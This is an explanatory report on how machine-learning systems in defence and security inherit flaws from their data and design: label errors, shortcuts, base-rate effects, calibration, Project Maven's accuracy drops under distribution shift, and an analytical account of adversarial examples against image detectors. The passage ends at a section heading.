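# Inherited Flaws in Machine-Learning Systems and Their Reliability in Defence and Security

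## How a learned system takes on the flaws of its data and its makers' choices

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of written rules. Developers collect examples, choose a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers (its parameters), and run a procedure that adjusts those numbers until the outputs fit the examples, which produces a model. Armed forces and police are using or testing such models to pick out vehicles in aerial images, match faces and recommend targets.

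A learned system depends on its examples and on the people who gathered and labelled them, decided what to optimise and chose the tests. An inherited flaw is a weakness that comes from that data or those choices. An adversary can exploit some inherited flaws, while others cause unintended errors that occur mostly with certain groups of people, in certain places or in certain weather.

### What training does

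A classifier is a model that assigns each input to a category. It might, for example, sort patches of an aerial photograph into those that contain a tank and those that do not. Its developers start with thousands of images for which somebody has already recorded the right answer, called the label. Before training, the model's outputs are close to guesses. A loss function turns each output into a penalty, in the simplest case 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training changes the model's parameters a little at a time to lower the average penalty, and stops when the average no longer falls.

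*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes training as a search for the function *f* that minimises the expected value of *J*(*f*(*x*), *y*), where *x* is an input, *y* its label and *J* the loss. The expectation is over the training data, which may differ from the world the system will work in.

Only the data and the objective constrain the model. Suppose every tank in the training images stands on sand and no other vehicle does. A rule that detects sand then scores as well as a rule that detects tanks, so training does not favour the second. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the objective as the only guidance the learning algorithm has about what a good output looks like, and advises testers to find out which objective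 the developers chose.

Average accuracy can also hide failures on rare cases. If 5% of the images show snow, a model that fails on every snowy image and succeeds on all the others is still 95% accurate. Suresh and Guttag point out that even a perfectly representative sample will probably produce a less robust model for a group that makes up 5% of the population, because the sample contains so few examples of that group.

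### Where flaws enter

Each stage of development can add a flaw, starting with data collection. ImageNet is a public set of 1.2 million labelled photographs that researchers have used for more than a decade to train and compare image classifiers. About 45% of the photographs come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a 2017 experiment in which an ImageNet classifier did worse on categories such as "bridegroom" when the photographs came from Pakistan or India than when they came from North America or Western Europe.

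Someone then has to label the data. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators rechecked the ImageNet images that researchers use to score models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from several categories, although the original scheme allowed only one label per image, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the thousand categories. One picture labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Another, labelled as a Saharan horned viper, shows a sidewinder, which the team identified by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The original label often reflected the search query used to find the picture. The new annotators were not wildlife experts either, so the 12% estimate has errors of its own.

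A label can also be accurate but record the wrong thing. For example, a developer who wants to predict crime may use police data on arrests as a stand-in, or proxy, and the model then learns to predict arrests instead.

When developers choose a model's objective and architecture (its general form), they also decide which mistakes matter. An objective that squares each error gives large errors more weight than one that uses each error's absolute size. Developers can instead train a model to do as well as possible in the worst case, but this usually lowers its average performance. With a classifier, they must weigh missed targets against false alarms, and if they don't choose the balance deliberately, the default setting determines it. Using a single model for everyone can also be a mistake. For example, patients of different sexes may show different symptoms of the same condition, so one set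 of parameters may suit neither sex.

The most typical flaw of training itself is the shortcut, which Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, describes as a rule that holds in the training data but fails in the real world. The sand in the tank example is one. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which each of five target sounds was paired with a companion sound, such as a car with a male voice. Some classifiers were trained on recordings that included the companion, and others on clean recordings without it. On clean test recordings, the classifiers trained with companions found fewer of the target sounds than the clean-trained ones in all five cases. On test recordings that included the companions, they did better than the clean-trained ones in four of the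 five cases. The pairing of a dog with a clock showed no evidence of a shortcut, so a misleading companion in the data can lead to a shortcut but does not always do so.

Shortcuts are common. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, backgrounds, rare words and habits of clinical practice among those researchers have found. Shortcuts are also hard to remove because, as Konstantinov found, they spread through a whole network rather than sitting in any one layer.

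Standard testing can miss these flaws. Developers typically hold back 10 to 30% of their data and score the finished model on it, but the held-back data come from the same collection, with the same gaps and labelling habits. Cook and Klawa (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, planted systematic labelling errors in both the training data and the data used to check the model. The models still appeared to perform well with up to 25% of the labels wrong. Klawa works for a data-labelling contractor and the paper promotes a labelling method, so the exact figure deserves some caution. The mechanism is hard to dispute, though, because a model that reproduces a labelling error is scored as correct whenever the test labels contain the same error.

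ImageNet also shows the reverse effect, in which flawed labels cause correct answers to be marked wrong. When Volkov and colleagues rescored existing models on their corrected labels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for conventionally trained classifiers and by 5 to 6% for large models that handle both text and images. Part of the rise comes from more lenient scoring, which accepts any valid label for an image that has several. Even so, the old labels had lowered the large models' scores much more than those of the conventional classifiers. The errors also carry over into later test sets that reuse ImageNet's images or categories.

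The last flaw arises in deployment, where the inputs a system receives may differ from those it was trained on. This difference is called a distribution shift, and its cause can be as small as a dirty camera lens, one of the Department of Defense's examples, or as large as an enemy changing tactics. An adversary can also cause errors deliberately, by planting material in the training data (data poisoning) or by altering an input so that the model gets it wrong (an adversarial example).

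### Three meanings of bias

People use "bias" for at least three different things, and arguments about military AI often slide between them.

In statistics, bias is a systematic distortion. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrasts it with random error, which balances out on average. A rangefinder that always reads ten metres too long is biased, and averaging its readings won't correct the error. Averaging does help when a rangefinder is only imprecise, with readings scattered evenly around the true distance.

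The second meaning is unequal error, where a system works well overall but badly for some group. The third is social prejudice in the data, which can exist even when every record is correct. If security forces have watched one district far more closely than its neighbours, they will have found more suspects there, and an accurate record of past targets will be weighted towards that district.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Suresh and Guttag give two invented cases. An engineer finds that a smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces, and collecting more pictures of women reduces the problem. A colleague finds that a model for rating job candidates scores women lower, but collecting more data on women changes nothing. More data helped the smile detector because it had lacked examples of women. The hiring model already had plenty, but its labels were human ratings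 that had marked women down, so more labels from the same source repeated the prejudice.

The most careful attempt to define bias in military systems is *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Blanchard and Bruun found no agreed meaning among experts or governments. Some writers use the word neutrally. In that sense, a self-driving car trained on London data is biased because it drives best in London, though there may be nothing wrong with that. Others reserve the word for unfairness, which is mostly what governments mean when they raise the subject. Blanchard and Bruun therefore propose defining bias in military AI as systemically skewed performance that leads a system to behave in unjustifiably different ways depending on social characteristics such as race, gender and class, with the risk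 of perpetuating or worsening harmful or discriminatory outcomes.

A later report, SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, adds that the inclination is unintentional. This excludes a weapon programmed to look for one type of enemy tank, because its inclination towards those tanks is intended.

Engineers also need a wider definition of bias, one that covers systematic error that affects some groups, places or conditions more than others, or that favours one kind of answer. A vehicle detector that fails in fog is biased under this definition, but not under SIPRI's unless the people living in the foggy areas belong to a particular group.

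Blanchard and Bruun trace bias to three sources. The deepest is society, whose inequalities predate the system and turn up in its data, as when designers take the male body as the standard for judging what a weapon does to people. The second is data processing and algorithm development, where the main worry is proxies, such as a developer treating age or gender as a sign of combatant status. The third is use. A threat-detection tool trained on rural data may be inaccurate in a city, and a system that keeps adjusting to feedback may take on its operators' preferences. NIST instead divides bias into systemic, statistical and human categories, but it also treats faulty data as only part of the problem.

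A flawed targeting system can mistake civilians for threats or fail to detect them. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, give a hypothetical example of each. In the first, a system built on the assumption that prepaid phone cards mark out the enemy treats civilians as threats in a place where migrant workers also use the cards. In the second, a system for detecting civilians may not register people in wheelchairs because its training data included few of them, and a commander estimating the harm from a strike would leave them out of the count.

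### Counting the errors

A false positive is an alarm about something that is not a target, and the false positive rate is the share of non-targets that the system wrongly flags. A false negative is a target that the system misses, and the false negative rate is the share of targets it misses. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, which is what an operator needs to know when an alarm sounds.

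Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends heavily on the base rate, the share of examined objects that are targets. Suppose a system scans 10,000 objects, of which 100 are targets, with a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 5%. It will correctly flag 90 targets and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 other objects. Only 90 of its 585 alarms are correct, a precision of about 15%.

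Roughly 17 alarms in 20 are false, even though both error rates seem low, because there are 99 harmless objects for every target. In the table, the two error rates stay fixed and only the number of targets changes.

| Targets among 10,000 objects | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

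A test set in which half the items are targets is convenient to build, but it would give a precision of 95% for a system whose alarms are mostly wrong in the field. If only 100 of 10,000 items are targets, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.9% for even half the alarms to be right.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because targets are rare. The system in the example classifies 9,495 of 10,000 objects correctly, or about 95%. A program that never raised an alarm would score 99%, though it would find no targets. The Department of Defense gives the similar example of a terrorism predictor that always answers "no", which would be right 99.99999% of the time but useless. Developers can usually catch more targets by lowering the threshold for an alarm, but this also increases false alarms. The acceptable number of false alarms per target found depends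 on the mission, and no formula can determine it.

### When a system says how sure it is

Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer. A model is well calibrated if these scores match how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. Accuracy and calibration can move in opposite directions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the networks of its day were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated.

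Those older networks were overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that newer image models are underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their confidence scores imply. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.094, or about nine percentage points, for ConvNeXt, a newer model with 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet. The Vision Transformer, an older and less accurate design, had a gap of 0.038. A simple correction to the scores after training reduced ConvNeXt's gap to 0.016.

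That repair works only under conditions close to those in which the developers made it. Hekler and colleagues also tested the models on artificially corrupted images at five levels of severity. At the two most severe levels, every correction they tried left EVA, another of the newer models, worse calibrated than no correction did. The patterns they found on web photographs did not carry over well to medical images either.

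A change in the base rate alone can spoil calibration. Suppose the system in the table reports 95% confidence with every alarm. That score is accurate on the half-and-half test set. With 100 targets in 10,000, only 15% of the alarms reported at 95% confidence are right, although the system detects targets and rejects non-targets as well as before.

### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

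The Department of Defense regards older AI whose rules programmers wrote by hand as "just software" and tests it with long-established methods. It says comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many machine-learning components, for five reasons: their outputs are unpredictable in practice, small changes in input can change those outputs sharply, some models are too complex and opaque to inspect, the models have enormous numbers of parameters, and their behaviour depends in complicated ways on the training data.

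Testers do not fly an aircraft at every possible speed and height. They try a selection of points and assume that behaviour changes smoothly between them. Where it does not, they can usually predict the sudden change from physics, as they can for speeds close to that of sound. Machine learning has no comparable theory for predicting where sudden changes lie. Failures can occur anywhere in the range of conditions, including the middle, so a test plan that samples widely spaced points will tend to make the system look more predictable than it is. Good average performance is therefore weak evidence about the worst case, which testers have to look for separately.

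Engineers can estimate a pump's failure rate from its history, but they cannot estimate a model's error rate the same way, because software does not wear out. Developers also keep retraining their models, so the version in the field may not be the one that passed the test. General-purpose models that generate text or images raise a further difficulty, because people often use them for tasks their developers never trained them to do.

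Learned systems are also harder to repair. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in a primer on attacks against machine learning that developers often cannot patch a vulnerability in a model the way they would patch ordinary software. A programmer can rewrite a faulty line of code, but a model's faulty behaviour may come from a very large number of parameters that also produce everything the model does well.

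### Reliability and trust

A system's reliability is the probability that it does its job under stated conditions for a stated period. The Department of Defense describes trust as people's belief that a system can be depended on, particularly when the situation is uncertain or the user is vulnerable. It treats reliance, which means actually using the system in those situations, as the main consequence of trust, and calls trust calibrated when people's reliance matches the system's performance.

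An operator can trust a system too much or too little, and this changes how useful the system is even when its error rates stay the same. If a system flags 585 of 10,000 objects, including 90 of the 100 targets among them, an operator who acts on every alarm will be wrong about 85% of the time. One who gets tired of false alarms and switches the system off loses the 90 correct detections. An operator who treats each alarm as a reason to look again benefits from the system, because it leaves only 585 objects to check instead of 10,000.

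In a decision-support system, where software recommends and a person formally decides, the human check protects against the software's errors only if the person can recognise them. People also sometimes follow a machine's advice against other evidence, a tendency called automation bias. In addition, a system that is reliable under stated conditions may not be reliable under others. An operator who learned to trust a detector on a test range may trust it as much in a place where the light, the terrain and the number of real targets are all different.

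## Vehicle recognition from the air when conditions change

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically, because its drones were recording more footage than analysts could watch. Maven's image-recognition models later moved from deserts to the Philippines and then to Ukraine, and their accuracy fell sharply each time. The public evidence comes mainly from officers' remarks and journalists' interviews, so the figures are rough. Laboratory experiments on radar images give better evidence about the causes.

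### Maven's accuracy

Project Maven sent its first models to Somalia. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the project, told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the models examined each video frame separately and found an object in some frames but not in others, so their markers flickered on the screen. They also marked far too many things. Analysts quickly stopped using them, and tried again only after the project sent someone who understood the analysts' work to help adjust the display. A model later detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed.

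Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gave a much more favourable early figure, about 80% accuracy on people, vehicles and types of building a week into combat trials. The two accounts may be compatible. If the 80% refers to single frames, a marker would be missing from one frame in five, or six frames in every second of ordinary video.

New terrain caused a much larger drop. Manson told The Wire China that models which had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine the models could not recognise tanks, distinguish intact ones from those with their turrets blown off, or find objects in snow. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30%.

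The most quoted figures on Maven's accuracy appeared in Bloomberg in 2024. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Maven correctly identified objects roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The Kyiv Independent describes the figures more narrowly, as how often soldiers and Maven correctly identified a tank, and says Maven's rate dropped to 30% in snow.

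Neither account states how many images the testers used or how they counted false alarms. Neither gives a figure for soldiers looking at snow, so Maven's 30% can't fairly be compared with the soldiers' 84%. According to Manson, the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. Manson works for Bloomberg, so the interviews and the 2024 figures may share sources. They are reasonable evidence that Maven did worse than people at that time and far worse in snow, but not of the exact gap.

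### The Air Force missile test

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition model. The news site Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The model first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the model was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the second set, though its confidence was 90%.

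The 90% figure was the model's own confidence, and Simpson gave no measured accuracy for the original conditions. People sometimes misreport the result as a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test cannot show which of them caused the failure. Simpson blamed the training data.

### Drones and ships in 2025 and 2026

Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He thought it worked better in large offensives, where targets are in the open. This is one manufacturer's estimate rather than a test result, but Matviyuk has a commercial reason to give a higher number.

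The US military has collected a large set of images of Chinese vessels to train models for drones. Manson reports in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the resulting models sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, but that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the drones. This is partly because deliveries were late and drone makers preferred their own software. Conditions at sea also contributed, since spray on the lens of a boat with only one camera can make the model lose the ship it is tracking.

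### Distribution shift

Snow, a new viewing angle and camouflage all cause a distribution shift. If the training images contain no snow, training cannot correct the mistakes a model makes on snowy ones.

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) Acquisition and Policy Implications* (Novak, 2021), a paper for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, distinguishes three forms of shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when snow covers a tank. In prior probability shift, the mix of targets changes, as when an enemy brings up more trucks and fewer tanks. In concept drift, the correct label for the same input changes. For example, if an army captures enemy tanks and uses them, an image once correctly labelled "hostile" may now show a friendly vehicle.

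Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured the effect of viewing angle under controlled conditions. The images came from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds pictures of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and in any weather. The images showed 40 types of civilian vehicle at angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees below the horizontal. Shaya trained networks on images from some angles and tested them on images from the others, always with 230 images per vehicle type.

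Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89% on held-back images from that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57% at test angles 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Guessing would give 2.5%. The size of the gap was not the only influence, because accuracy held up much better when networks moved between 30 and 45 degrees than when they moved to 60. A change of angle alone could make a good classifier wrong most of the time, so the angle is a plausible contributor to the Air Force result.

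Changing the location reduced accuracy even more. Shaya trained networks on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on a factory area, an urban area and woodland. Accuracy was 96.8% on held-back images from the training scenes and 22.8% on the new ones.

### Shortcuts in radar images

According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a popular story about a neural network that seemed to detect tanks but had learned the time of day when the photographs were taken is probably untrue. A similar problem has been documented in MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been radar researchers' main benchmark for more than 25 years.

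Networks now score about 99% on MSTAR. To find out how much of that depends on the vehicle, Shaya blanked out the centre of every image, leaving a strip of ground 16 pixels wide around the edge, and trained and tested a network on what remained. The network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time. Shaya repeated the experiment on the newer 40-vehicle set, ATRNet-STAR, and also ran the reverse, in which the network saw only a square centred on the vehicle.

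| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and nearby ground | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Networks can identify a vehicle in MSTAR from the ground around it because of how the images were made. Each class of vehicle had its own ground characteristics, which were similar in the training and test images. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) attributes part of the effect to the ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the ground's. Varying that ratio at random made the networks depend less on the ground, but large networks still overfit to it.

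The background-only scores show that the ground contains usable information, but not that a network uses it when the vehicle is also visible. Evidence that it does comes from the new scenes, where removing most of the background raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%. Shaya also cites an experiment by Belloni and colleagues, who trained a network on whole MSTAR images and then blanked out parts of the test images. Accuracy fell from 98% to 33% without the ground and to 27% without the vehicle. Some of each fall may come from the blanking itself, because blanked images are unfamiliar to such a network.

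The shortcut explains only part of the failure in new scenes. Networks that saw just the square around the vehicle scored 94.7% on the training scenes and 30.8% elsewhere, so most of the loss remained. The square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's bounding box only 45, so about two thirds of an image meant to show only the vehicle was still ground or radar shadow. The training set was also narrow: 29 of the 40 vehicle types appeared in just one scene.

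### Equal scores, different models

Training can also produce many models that do equally well on the test but behave differently elsewhere, a problem known as underspecification. One tank detector might rely on the shape of the gun barrel and another on the tracks. Both could pass the same test, and the difference would appear only when, for example, a crew covered the barrel with branches.

According to Novak's account of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues at Google used the same training process to produce fifty versions of an image-recognition model. All fifty did well on the ordinary test, but their results on stress tests varied widely. Some that handled pixelated images well did badly on high-contrast images. Developers can train many versions and keep the one that does best on the stress tests,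 but this is expensive, and Novak warns that perhaps no single model will pass them all.

Shaya found a similar case when comparing two networks on radar images. SARATR-X was pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, and ConvNeXt, Shaya's main network, on ordinary photographs. Both scored 99.1% on MSTAR, and their scores on familiar ATRNet-STAR scenes were within half a point of each other. But SARATR-X did 4 to 6 points better when only the background was visible, which suggests that it relied more on the background as a shortcut. When Shaya trained both networks on the two simple scenes and tested them on the new ones, SARATR-X scored 16.8% and ConvNeXt 22.8%.

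That ranking does not always hold. ATRNet-STAR reported the reverse, with 19.5% for SARATR-X and 16.5% for ConvNeXt. Repeated runs of Shaya's training differed by only about a percentage point, so training settings probably mattered more here than chance. A buyer comparing the two networks on the standard test would have seen almost none of these differences.

### Why confidence stays high

A typical classifier computes a score for each category it knows. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives shares that add up to 1. The largest share is the model's confidence.

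Suppose a network trained to recognise three vehicles gives an image scores of 5, 2 and 1. Raising e to the power of each score gives about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so the network's confidence in the first vehicle is 148.4 divided by their total of 158.5, or 94%. This calculation only compares the first vehicle with the other two, and doesn't measure how far the image is from the training data. A fourth vehicle, absent from that data, could produce the same scores and the same 94% if it looked a little like the first vehicle and hardly at all like the others.

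The table compares the Air Force result with two hypothetical calibrated models.

| Case | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model in familiar conditions (hypothetical) | 90% | 90% | None |
| Air Force model on the second set of data | 90% | About 25% | About 65 points |
| Equally inaccurate but calibrated model (hypothetical) | 25% | 25% | None |

With better calibration, the operator would have had a warning, although the system would not have identified any more missiles. If every answer had a confidence score near 90%, a rule that sent answers below 80% to an analyst would have sent none. Correcting the scores after training is not a dependable solution, since Hekler and colleagues found that such corrections can make calibration worse on badly degraded images.

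### What the remedies have achieved

The most direct remedy is to collect images from more places, angles and seasons, but variety helps only if it includes the conditions of use. With the total number of images fixed, Shaya's networks averaged 57.9% accuracy at a 15-degree gap after training at one angle, 57.5% after two and 56.3% after three. Replacing half the 30-degree training images with 15-degree ones lowered accuracy in tests at 45 degrees from 71.0% to 63.9%. An army that can add images without removing any may get better results.

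Uneven image collection can reduce accuracy on the vehicle types left out. Shaya gave a network images of most vehicle types at the test angle but omitted that angle for a few types. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on the omitted types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at the test angle. The network misclassified most images of the omitted types as types it had seen at that angle. Armed forces could easily create this imbalance, because they can photograph their own vehicles from any direction but have few pictures of an enemy's.

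Whitty (2022) points out in *The Battle with Data* that labelled military images are also scarce. They are expensive to produce, too. Manson told The Wire China that the US agency overseeing part of Maven has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Even with the large collection of Chinese ship images, accuracy is still below the level the military wants.

Developers can get more from their existing images by removing the background before training. In Shaya's new scenes, this raised an ordinary network's accuracy by 8 percentage points, bringing it close to the best published result of its kind, 33.6%. At that accuracy, about two in three answers are still wrong. Pretraining on radar images did not solve the problem.

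Synthetic images, which developers generate from real ones, could show a rare missile from angles that no camera has captured. Defense One reported in 2021 that their use was growing but gave no accuracy figures. The value of synthetic images depends on whether they reproduce the features that matter in the field, and developers can check this only against real images taken there.

Another approach is to detect unfamiliar inputs and pass them to a person. One method records the network's internal response to each training image and raises a warning when its response to a new image is too far from all of them. If developers set the distance threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, analysts will receive 500 needless warnings for every 10,000 familiar images. The method also inherits the network's shortcuts, so if the network responds mostly to the ground, an unknown vehicle on familiar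 ground may raise no warning. In a completely new landscape, nearly every image might raise an accurate warning, but analysts would then have to do all the work themselves.

Monitoring a whole stream of data can reveal a shift that single images do not, and Novak recommends treating such a shift as a signal to retrain. Users sometimes notice the problem first. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) reports that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps saw a Maven algorithm get worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Probasco gives no before-and-after scores. The corps and its contractors developed and tested new versions on a 90-day cycle tied to military exercises.

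Ukraine provides the clearest example of retraining during a war. US forces gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and pressed their contractors to retrain the models overnight. The scores that had dropped to 10 to 30% began to rise, though Manson gives no final figure and says the recovery took time. A retrained model may also be worse than the old one at something else. Whitty therefore recommends comparing each new version's results with its predecessor's before use, but warns that the pace of battle may leave little time for maintenance.

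## Patterns that fool image detectors

Snow and unfamiliar terrain make an image detector fail by accident. An adversary can also make it fail on purpose by changing how an object looks to the camera, a technique known as an adversarial example. The change can be too small for a person to notice in a digital image, but on a real vehicle it has to be large and visible, and it works less reliably.

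### The first examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer. They found one for every image they tried. In one case the network labelled a school bus an ostrich, although people could not tell the altered picture from the original. Many of the altered images also fooled networks that had a different design or were trained on different images. In the same year, Biggio and colleagues published similar attacks on simpler classifiers, including one that detected malicious PDF files.

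Searching for these patterns was slow until Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy found a one-step method, described in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). In their best-known example, a network recognised a picture of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After they changed each pixel by about the smallest amount an ordinary image file can record, the network labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

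### The attacker's problem

Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss *J*. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise it:

maximise *J*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*

Here *x* is the original image, *y* its correct label, *δ* the change and *ε* the most that any pixel may change. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a tank with a picture of a cow, and "cow" would then be the correct label. Some researchers instead limit the length of *δ*, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For printed patches, they usually limit the area, so the attacker may use any printable colours but only on a small part of the scene.

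A linear model shows why tiny changes can be enough. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and the attacker may change each pixel by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the attacker raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers the others, each pixel adds 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 to the score. Together they add 10,000 × 0.0005 = 5.

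Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Their typical combined effect grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so it is 0.0005 × √10,000 = 0.05, a hundred times smaller than if every change pushed the result in the same direction. The gap widens as images get larger.

| Pixels | Effect of aligned changes | Typical effect of random changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
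| 10,000 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.5 |

Suppose a positive score means "tank", and the model converts scores to confidence with the logistic function. It then classifies an image with a score of 2 as a tank with 88% confidence. A pattern that lowers the score by 5, to −3, reduces that confidence to 5%. A tester who added random noise of the same strength would see the score move by only about 0.05 and might conclude that the model was robust.

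### Three explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost like the linear model above. Their one-step attack would be the best possible attack on a linear model, and it also worked on deep networks. It made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of images from a standard set of handwritten digits, though with a much larger change per pixel than in the panda picture. When they gradually increased the change along one direction, the network's scores moved in nearly straight lines. This near-linear behaviour explains how small changes add up, but not why training settles on weights that an attacker can exploit.

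In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues suggested that images contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict the label. Training rewards a model for using them, and an attacker can easily change them because they are faint.

To test whether the faint patterns that fool image detectors carry real information, researchers added such patterns to training photographs so that a network misclassified them, for example taking a dog for a cat. They then relabelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer and trained a new network on the result. To a person, nearly all the new labels were wrong. The new network still classified 63% of unaltered test photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The patterns must have carried real information about cats and the other categories, because the new network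 had little else to learn from.

Unlike the shortcuts in radar images, which stopped working when the scene changed, the faint patterns remain reliable in ordinary test images and fail mainly when somebody tampers with them. They don't explain every adversarial example. In a published reply, Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not fool other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary images. Those examples seem to result from errors in one particular model.

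The remaining explanation is a shortage of data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues analysed a simple artificial problem with two overlapping clouds of points, where a single example can be enough to learn a rule that is accurate on ordinary points. For a rule that also withstands small deliberate changes, the number of examples needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions, which means on the order of 100 for a 10,000-pixel image. In their experiments on real images, accuracy on deliberately altered images also kept rising as they added training data. Carmon and colleagues (2019) later raised this accuracy by more than five percentage points by adding 500,000 unlabelled photographs.

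The three explanations are largely compatible. A nearly linear model can add up many faint patterns, and more data may help it rely on more robust ones.

### Why an attack on one model can work on another

An army rarely has a copy of its enemy's software, so an attacker would usually have to design a pattern against a substitute model and hope that it also fools the real one. Models trained on similar data tend to learn similar patterns, so the attacker has a reasonable chance. In the linear example, suppose a second model's weights have the same sign as the first model's on only 60% of the pixels. The attacker's changes push the wrong way on the other 40%, so the net effect falls to 5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 1, which is still about twenty times the effect of random changes.

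Ilyas and colleagues found evidence for this when they altered photographs using one network and trained networks of several other designs on them. The designs that learned most from those photographs were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network.

Transfer is far from certain, though, especially between models that work differently. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* that vehicle camouflage designed against a single detector did much worse against detectors of a different type. Camouflage designed against four dissimilar detectors at once transferred better.

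Attacks that succeed in research can fail against commercial products. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on four car models from leading US brands. The attacks used stickers meant to stop a car's software from recognising stop signs and speed-limit signs. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

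Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to memory. Once these cars detect a sign, they remember it until they have passed it, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If an attack worked 90% of the time at each of 20 independent moments, it would succeed throughout 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there. A fake that worked 10% of the time at each of those moments would succeed at least once in 88% of cases. Real video frames are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect. A drone that tracks vehicles from frame to frame might likewise be somewhat harder to hide vehicles from and easier to fool with decoys.

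### Printed and painted patterns

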